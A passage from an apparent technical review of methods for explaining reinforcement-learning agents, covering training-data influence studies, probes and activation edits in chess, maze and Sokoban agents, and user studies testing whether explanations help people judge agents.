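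RICE also simplifies the mask's training. It maximises the masked agent's return and adds a reward for each randomised step, which cut training time by 17%. This assumes that a random action is never better, on average, than following the agent's policy. That may be false for an agent that needs repair, in the states where it goes wrong, and the StateMask study found a similar design less faithful for poorly trained agents. But Cheng and colleagues report that the two masks did about equally well in their tests. Both need a simulator, and neither can help much if the agent has never been near the states that a good policy would visit.

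### Tracing a decision to training data

Knowing that a step was critical does not explain how the agent learned to act as it did there. The simplest approach is to search the training record for a similar observation and play a video of what the agent did next. Towers and colleagues call this a dataset similarity explanation, and people who saw one identified the agent's goal 53.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. However, the agent might have made the same decision without the training experience shown in the video.

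A researcher can test whether an experience mattered by removing it and training again. *TREX* does this with groups of experiences for simulated robots that balance two objectives, such as speed and saving energy. It records 25 episodes, cuts them into pieces of 20 steps, groups similar pieces, and trains a new policy for each group with that group left out. If the new policy is slower but uses less energy, the missing behaviour probably favoured speed. If it does worse on both, it may simply have had too little good data. The recordings come from the finished agent, so the method shows which behaviours a new policy needs in order to imitate that agent. It doesn't identify the experiences the original agent learned from.

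Retraining a large network for every group is expensive. A method that Hu and colleagues published in 2025, and that *BXRL* describes, estimates the effect from gradients. It compares the change in the network's weights that would make an action more likely with the change that one training record produced:

Influence = (change that favours the action) · (change due to the record)

With two weights, if the first change is (2, 1) and the second is (3, −1), the influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so the record pushed the agent towards the action. A negative result would mean the record pushed the agent away from it. The estimate covers only one round of training, so it misses cases where an update led the agent to collect better data later. It also does not show what the agent would have done without the record.

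### D'BEAST: replaying a driver's training without its mistakes

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) avoids estimates by studying an agent simple enough for an exact calculation. The agent drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, and stores its Q-values in a table rather than a neural network. Every 0.2 seconds it reads seven features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance to an object, each reduced to a few levels, and picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. The full task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked car and a pedestrian.

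The agent learned in six stages, each starting from the previous stage's table, with help from a rule-based teacher. A logged update is a *bad experience* if it involved a safety event. The agent loses 100 points for leaving the road, which also ends the episode, and 1 point for minor hazards such as touching the edge of the lane.

To measure what these experiences contributed, the program restores the table from the start of a stage and repeats the logged updates in their original order, with the original learning rates. It recalculates each target from the table it is rebuilding, so a change to one update carries through to later ones. There are three versions:

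- FULL repeats every update and reproduces the trained table exactly.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties. An episode that ended in a crash still ends there.

The researchers then ran each policy from 40 starting positions not used in training:

| Stage | FULL reached goal | SKIP reached goal | NEUTRALIZE reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
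| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop, pedestrian and full-task stages, removing the penalties did at least as much harm as removing the experiences. One likely reason is that the agent earns points for progress, so without a penalty it can come to favour driving fast towards the edge of the road. Skipping the experiences may instead leave a dangerous action with an optimistic starting value. In a separate test on a small grid with a cliff, the value of stepping off was −109 under FULL but stayed at 0 under SKIP, where the agent kept falling.

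The goal rates do not show which experiences affected a particular decision. In 143 cases, FULL reached the goal and one of the other policies failed. In 140 of these, FULL would have acted differently at at least one of the failing policy's last ten decisions, and the researchers selected the latest such decision. Counting repeated situations once left 47 decisions. For each one, the program searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that changed FULL's choice when removed or neutralised.

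It found such a group for all 47 decisions, and in 46 cases FULL switched to the failing policy's action. A single experience was enough for 25 of them. In one example, FULL preferred to brake and steer left, while SKIP accelerated straight ahead and left the road. The search traced FULL's choice to episode 435, in which accelerating from the same state had taken the car off the road. These are the differences in Q-value between the two actions:

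| Treatment of the experience from episode 435 | Braking left minus accelerating straight | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | +6.14 | Brake left |
| Kept without its penalty | +0.48 | Brake left |
| Removed | −1.49 | Accelerate straight |

The penalty therefore contributed 5.66 of the total change of 7.63, and the rest of the experience contributed 1.97.

Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere never changed a decision, but this is a weak check because distant entries in a table rarely affect each other. Removing unpenalised experiences of the rejected action in the same state is a stronger check, and it changed 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed, so bad experiences are not always the only ones that influence a choice.

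The researchers also let the failing policy drive up to the explained decision and then handed control to FULL. FULL reached the goal in three of nine valid runs. In the other six, the handover came at most four steps before the car left the road, too late for FULL to recover. Without the explaining experiences, FULL failed in all nine runs.

Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once and did not test the effect of removing an equal number of ordinary updates. Bad experiences made up 22% of updates in the full task, so some of the collapse may come from losing so much data. Many choices in that task were nearly tied, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best Q-values, so a small edit could easily reverse them. Replaying a fixed log also doesn't show how the agent would have explored if it had trained without those experiences.

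D'BEAST is an exact reference case for checking methods that estimate the influence of training data, but it is not evidence about deep networks. Updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged at that moment, but updating a network changes weights that many states share, so a network's decision may not depend on one or two experiences in the same way.

### Defining a behaviour as a number

An agent's habit may need explaining even when no single decision does. *BXRL* gives the example of a music service that answers 10% of requests with "The Final Countdown". The paper proposes defining a behaviour as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, which is larger the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour.

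For tailgating, the function takes a fixed set of situations in which the car ahead is close, and averages the probability that the agent does not slow down:

m(policy) = average over the situations of [1 − P(slow down)]

If the agent slows down with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 in three such situations, m is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7. Because the situations are fixed, a program can compute m without running new episodes and calculate how each weight in the network affects it. The gradient method above could then estimate which training records increased tailgating in general, not just one action in one state. Shapley values could divide m among the agent's inputs.

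*BXRL* measures one behaviour during the training of a highway-driving agent, but implements none of these explanations. The measure uses six hand-picked situations in which turning or accelerating led to a crash within two steps. Choosing the situations is the main difficulty. For example, a measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead would miss overtaking by an agent that waits until the gap is 10 metres. It could also include situations that the agent never meets, where its action probabilities may be arbitrary.

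## Reading goals and plans from inside the network

Two agents with the same score on a behavioural measure, such as the tailgating score, can be pursuing different goals. Some researchers look for the goal in the network's *activations*, the numbers its hidden layers compute for each input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, the activations change with every frame.

### Probes, controls and edits

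A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads the activations z of one layer and computes a score for each possible answer k:

Score(k) = w(k) · z

To check whether a driving network represents the lane of the car ahead, a researcher records the network's activations in a few thousand situations and labels each with the correct lane. The researcher then trains the probe's weights w on this data, leaving the network unchanged. The probe gives each lane a score and predicts the lane with the highest one. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new situations.

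A high probe score may only mean that the answer is easy to read from the input. Researchers therefore also train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network with random weights. The probe on the trained network should score higher than both. A probe trained on random labels should fail on new situations.

The last step is to edit the activations and let the rest of the network run:

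z′ = z + α × w(k)

This pushes the activations towards answer k, and α sets how strongly. If the agent uses the information as the researcher believes, it should now act as though k were true. Adding a random vector of the same length is a useful control, since any large disturbance might change the action.

A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so the activation must be edited to check whether it affects the agent's choices. In the picture version of the five-square game, the treasure was always on the right in training and the agent always went right. Suppose one activation, z₁, is +1 when the treasure is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, while another, z₂, is always 1. A probe on z₁ is perfectly accurate whether or not the agent uses z₁ to choose its move. If the final layer computes the preference for moving right as 3 × z₁, changing z₁ from +1 to −1 changes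 the preference from 3 to −3 and the agent goes left. If it computes 3 × z₂, the same edit leaves the preference at 3.

### From CoinRun to the maze

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform video game. They built an interface that shows which objects the network detects and how each one affects its action and predicted return. They used it to trace one failure to an obstacle that was briefly hidden from view. At other moments the network responded to a feature that was not on the screen. These responses explained some errors in the predicted return but were too brief to affect the agent's actions. They also edited some of the network's weights by hand.

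McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether a chess network represents ideas that people already have names for. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The researchers trained probes on the network alone, using up to 100,000 positions per concept. The concepts included whether a player is in check and how the conventional program Stockfish scores the threats on the board.

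For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network. Their accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Within the network, it usually levelled off by the tenth of the 20 blocks. AlphaZero had therefore learned to represent many human concepts without seeing a human game. But McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes show correlation, not causation. For example, a probe could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. The score also contributed almost nothing when the researchers used six such concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position.

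In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing AlphaZero's activations changes its moves. They used sets of 100 chess puzzles, each set built around one strategic theme, and pushed the activations towards the vector for that theme. The network then chose the right move more often, and the gain was largest for vectors that had separated positions well in earlier tests. This suggests that at least some of these concepts affect the network's moves.

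An edit can also redirect an agent towards a different place. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a PPO agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Like the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle, it had learned to follow a cue that was never separated from the reward during training.

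In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple model based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted which route it would take with 82.4% accuracy. The agent's goal therefore depends on the maze, and saying that it wants the cheese is an incomplete explanation.

About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels by eye that were active at the position of the cheese. To test them, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

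Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to 5.5 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the place that activation represented. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese still steered the agent more effectively, so other parts of the network must also track where the cheese is.

Larger edits changed the agent's behaviour in only one direction. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner increased the agent's attraction to the corner, but subtracting the vector did not reduce it.

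### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. A good player has to plan ahead, which programs like AlphaZero do with a hand-coded search algorithm.

The agents in the Sokoban studies have no such algorithm. They use a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers with memory, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. DRC agents solve more levels when they get extra ticks before the first move, which looks like planning but might have another cause.

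Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never.

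Each probe read only the 32 numbers for its own square and had 160 parameters. After training on 3,000 episodes, the probes predicted the agent's future moves on new levels far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network stores this information square by square.

When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the predicted routes became more accurate.

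For the edits, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table shows the success rates for these edits and for a control that used random vectors of similar length.

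| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to the next, which shows why this control is necessary. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, so the effective sample is smaller than 200. Even so, the probe vectors did much better than the random ones in every layer.

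There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples of the agent revising its routes. Bush and colleagues found some indirect support by testing saved copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans.

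In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside a DRC agent that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation steps to improve its plan, though an observer might take the pacing for confusion.

### How the network extends and abandons a route

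Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels in the memory of a DRC agent and found that many hold the plan directly. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. They classed 59 channels as *path channels*, which hold the planned moves of the boxes, the agent or both. The other 37 include channels that mark targets or pick out the next move, and 21 whose function the researchers could not identify.

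Erasing the path channels' memory between moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

Editing the channels directly also worked better than making edits based on probes. Direct edits to the box channels made the agent switch to a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits. For the channels that hold the agent's own path, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well while relying partly on the wrong channels.

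The network extends a route with *kernels*, small tables of weights that it applies at every square to combine the activations of neighbouring squares. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 5. The box has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The first layers detect the box and the target, and activate the "box right" channel at squares 1 and 4.
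2. A forward kernel extends the route from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel extends it from square 4 to square 3. The two halves now meet.
3. Negative activations at the target and at walls stop the route from going too far.
4. If a route runs into a wall, the kernels carry the negative activation back along it. The route fades, and another one can take over.
5. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

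Other kernels let a route turn corners. They are weaker than the straight ones, so the network tends to extend a route in a straight line until something blocks it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fourth step by making the negative activations at a wall positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the edit kept the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold moves in the next ten steps or so. The researchers suggest that negative activations in these short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling conflicts between directions.

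The researchers also tested why the agent usually takes the shortest route. The network selects the route that connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shortest. A preference for shorter routes was also a plausible explanation, because the training reward deducts 0.1 points per step. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network selected the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter one had two, it selected the shorter one.

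### Plans that fade on larger boards

The agent trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. Its final layer accepts only that size, so for larger boards Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the layer with a probe that reads the next action from the agent's memory. On the original boards, this probe matched the final layer's action 77.9% of the time.

The agent solved a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on any larger version. It solved another level, which requires abandoning a route, at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. It failed at the larger sizes because activations in the path channels weakened with distance and, on long routes, faded before the two halves of the route met.

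In a simplified calculation where each square passes on 0.8 of its activation to the next, only about 0.01 (0.8²⁰) remains after 20 squares. Making the kernels 1.2 times as strong raises the factor to 0.96, and 0.44 remains. At 1.4 times, the factor is 1.12 and the activation grows almost tenfold.

The real network behaved in much the same way. Multiplying the kernels that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve the zigzag level up to 25 by 25 and the other level up to 40 by 40. At 1.4, the plan for the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the multiplier that solved a level of this size, but its detailed results support 1.2.) On much larger boards, plans faded again even with the stronger kernels. The explanation was good enough to predict a repair, which few explanations of game agents have achieved, but the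 repair works only within a narrow range.

Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An explanation drawn from inside a network can be faithful without being useful to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested usefulness by trying to teach chess grandmasters new concepts found in AlphaZero.

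The researchers looked for concepts without specifying them in advance. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines, and found a vector v whose dot product with the network's activations, v · z, was higher along the selected line. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept. They kept only concepts that this version did not already use but could learn, which removed 97.6% of them. They also removed concepts that human games explained as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

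Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

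Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move. The same player's score for that concept went from none out of four to two out of four on new puzzles.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample is small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too low. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

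The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The players may therefore have just learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge but consider less likely in such experienced players. The test on a weaker version of AlphaZero did include this comparison, and that version learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero, not whether they won more games.

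### Do the findings apply to other networks?

The Sokoban findings largely replicate in agents that differ only in their random starting weights. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC agents and found path channels and similar kernels in all of them. Most also showed the same competition between directions.

There is less evidence for other designs and games. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. DRC may be unusually easy to read because its memory has the same layout as the board, so a researcher knows where to look for each square. A network without that layout could plan in ways these probes would miss.

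Researchers have also studied look-ahead in a much more complex game, chess, using the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network without the search that normally accompanies it. In puzzles chosen to require thinking ahead, the study found that the network represents future moves and that changing those representations affects its choice of move. It did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does consider several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

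*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that other learned preferences can override look-ahead in Leela. When this happens, someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would predict the wrong move.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play noughts and crosses from a written description of the board. The trained models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models that had to answer in the same format. But they chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of the same board only about 57% of the time, and the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in text characters.

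Training made the best model's activations separate boards much more clearly by the stage of the game, which is easy to read from the description. Boards where a player must block or can force a win remained poorly separated. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models mostly learned to make better use of what the prompt already contains. However, they measured separation along one main axis of a simplified map of the activations, so other directions could still contain strategic information.

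Probes could also perfectly distinguish legal boards from impossible ones, yet the models responded to both with ordinary moves. This is another case where a probe can read information that the behaviour does not reflect, though the models had only been trained to answer with a move. The models learned to choose one move at a time in a game small enough to list every position, so the study can't show whether a language model trained on a longer game would learn to plan as the Sokoban agents did.

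## Testing whether explanations help people

The grandmaster study had no comparison group, and the same weakness can affect any study in which people see an explanation and then answer questions. In a good test, researchers ask questions with known answers, include a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation, and record confidence separately from accuracy.

### Choosing a task with a known answer

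| Task | Source of the right answer | How people could get it right without help |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | A run of the agent | The move is obvious from the screen |
| Identify the goal | The reward function used in training | One goal's explanations look unlike all the others |
| Pick the better agent | Each agent's average score | The score or the end of the episode is visible |
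| Find the fault | A fault the researcher planted | The agent visibly fails |

Gyevnar and Towers compare such tasks. Predicting the next action is easy to check, but people can often guess it, and the explanation can't mention the action without giving the answer away. Identifying the goal covers the whole episode, but the researcher has to train a separate agent for each goal. Intermediate goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, suit long tasks, but they have no agreed definition, so a researcher may have to label them by hand.

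Researchers who ask participants to choose the better agent have to define "better", because the right choice can depend on whether agents are judged by survival or points. Huber and colleagues tested GANterfactual-RL with three Pac-Man agents. The one they trained to fear ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average, compared with about 700 for the other two, but it scored 944 points, while the others scored 1,488 and 2,036.

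The clearest evidence that explanations help people comes from an experiment with a planted fault. Greydanus and colleagues showed people videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the hint pixels. After watching the plain videos, 67.7% of viewers thought this agent mainly used the ball. After seeing saliency maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. Everyone watched the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing, but a second viewing alone is unlikely to have drawn so many people's attention to a few pixels.

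### Ruling out other reasons for a right answer

When researchers ask people to compare agents, they have to remove clues that give the answer away. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked participants which of two Pac-Man agents played better, and blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, asked participants which of two agents was safer, but some of the explanations revealed whether the agent succeeded or failed in the end. They acknowledge that this directly influenced participants' choices.

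People also improve with practice. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that participants in a Pac-Man study were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. If all participants answer first without explanations and then with them, practice alone could produce a gain of this size. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to separate groups or by varying the order of the conditions. Comparing a new explanation with a weaker one shows which is better, but not whether either is better than no explanation.

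Random guessing can also be the wrong baseline for a single question. Suppose four goals are equally common and people answer "survive" 60% of the time, whatever they see. They will be right 60% of the time when the goal is survival, although their overall accuracy is still 25%.

### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers and colleagues used goal identification to compare four kinds of explanation in 2025. They trained a DQN agent for each of these goals in Ms. Pac-Man:

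- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: +0.5 for each time step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each time step alive.

The last goal is deliberately irrational, to test whether people can recognise unexpected behaviour. The study recruited 100 participants online, and each answered four questions about each kind of explanation, in random order. Each question showed a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision there. The participant chose the agent's goal and rated their confidence. Every screen appeared with all four goals, so the screen alone did not reveal the answer.

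The four explanations were a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training, a description and plot of its expected rewards over the next 40 time steps, a sentence stating its next action, and a SARFA saliency map. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident". The last column is the average rating, out of 5, of how well the explanation helped people understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
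|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training episode | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would score 25%. With 400 answers per explanation, luck could easily move that score four percentage points either way, so the last two results cannot be distinguished from guessing. The maps did not clearly make people worse, although the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagreed about which parts of the screen matter for each goal.

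The result for expected rewards depends on one goal, "lose a life". Participants identified it 50.5% of the time because it is the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it by the minus sign. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. When the explanation gave the next action in words, participants identified "survive" 46.5% of the time, but they chose that goal in 36% of all their answers about this explanation, so most of the apparent success came from a preference for that answer.

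Similar training episodes were the only explanation with which people did better than guessing for every goal. Their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. When the goal was eating dots, slightly more people chose pills and ghosts than the right answer. The episodes were shown as video, which let people watch the agent play, and the other explanations did not. The study had no group that watched an ordinary clip, so it can't show whether matching the clip to the current screen helped.

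### Confidence and ratings

Participants were confident in more than half of their answers about the next action in words, but only 28% of those answers were right. Accuracy was 21% when they were "very confident". Similar training episodes were the only explanation for which confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, which rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

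The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the next action in words almost as highly as the similar episodes, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with it. They rated expected rewards lowest, although their accuracy with these was the second highest. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may have rated how well they understood it rather than how much they learned from it about the goal. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings can vary with the wording of the question and with who answers. They recommend using ratings to learn what people prefer, alongside an objective measure of what people can do.

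These results come from one game and four goals, with only four questions per person for each explanation. The survey had no attention check partway through, and several participants found the instructions or explanations confusing. The agents also sometimes did badly at their own goals.

The Ms. Pac-Man task favoured explanations that look ahead. SARFA is designed to explain a single action, and Puri and colleagues found that it helped chess players solve puzzles that required finding a good move. The Ms. Pac-Man result is therefore a reason not to use these maps to work out an agent's goal, but they may still be useful for explaining one decision.

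### A strategy game with a control group

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people who had not studied AI into four groups, which saw saliency maps, bars showing the expected reward of each type, both, or no explanation. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice before seeing the explanation for it, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

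Only people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. When the researchers combined groups, those who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

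The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which expected penalties for damaging its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit allies, and its value estimates still included that risk after the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

The prediction results were much less encouraging. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group chose correctly, which left little room for an explanation to help. At some others, such as when the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally, no group did better than guessing. At three more, the control group did best and the group given both explanations did worst. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Hickling and colleagues report that a 2021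 review of 25 papers also found that explanations gave people too much information.

A single average would hide these differences. Researchers can find suitable questions by first testing candidates on people who see no explanations, then dropping those that are too easy or too hard.

### Adding saliency maps to selected clips

The 2021 study by Huber and colleagues separated the effect of choosing good clips from the effect of adding saliency maps. Its 133 participants, in four groups, watched either random clips or clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected, with or without maps. They picked the objects that mattered most to each of three agents, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf, and earned a small bonus if they chose the one with the higher score.

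| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for choosing objects | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Without maps, the selected clips significantly improved both results. Adding maps did not significantly improve either, and people who saw random clips with maps were worse at choosing objects. The maps may have helped people describe the strategies in their own words, but this effect was not significant (p = 0.088). Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. Because of these results, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* later replaced the maps with reward decomposition.

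The 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose the better agent more often with maps than without. However, each group included only four or five of them, too few to conclude that the maps suit experts.

### Trust in an agent that plays badly

People can come to trust an agent more without learning when it will fail. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) studied agents that played Amidar well only under conditions close to those in training. One agent seemed to hide from enemies and dodge them skilfully, but removing a single enemy lowered its average score.

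Their interface showed how far the agent's predicted return was from the actual return and how different the current state was from those in its training. It also showed how the agent would perform after a small change to the game, with a red border if its reward would fall below 75% of normal. Eighteen people watched the agents play, some with this interface and some with only video, and then predicted how well the agents would do in 36 new situations.

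| Measure | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 2.60 |
| Acceptance (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| Predictions of performance | Slightly better | Slightly worse |

The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in trust, but the detailed results give p = 0.058, apparently from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. The increase in acceptance was significant, but the acceptance questions were about whether the interface was useful, not whether the agent was. The explanation group also had about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the others.

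Even a significant increase in trust would not have been a success in itself, because these agents often failed when the game changed. For example, suppose a person playing alone scores 60 points a round. An agent scores 90 in rounds it can handle and 10 in the rest. These are the person's average scores over 12 rounds:

| When the person uses the agent | Agent can handle 8 rounds | Agent can handle 4 rounds |
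|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 60 |
| Always | 63 | 37 |
| Only when it can handle the round | 80 | 70 |

If an explanation persuades someone to use the agent in every round, they gain 3 points with the first agent and lose 23 with the second. A trust questionnaire would show an improvement in both cases. The explanation is most valuable if it helps the person tell the two kinds of round apart, which may mean trusting the agent less in some rounds.

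### Learning when to use a StarCraft II agent

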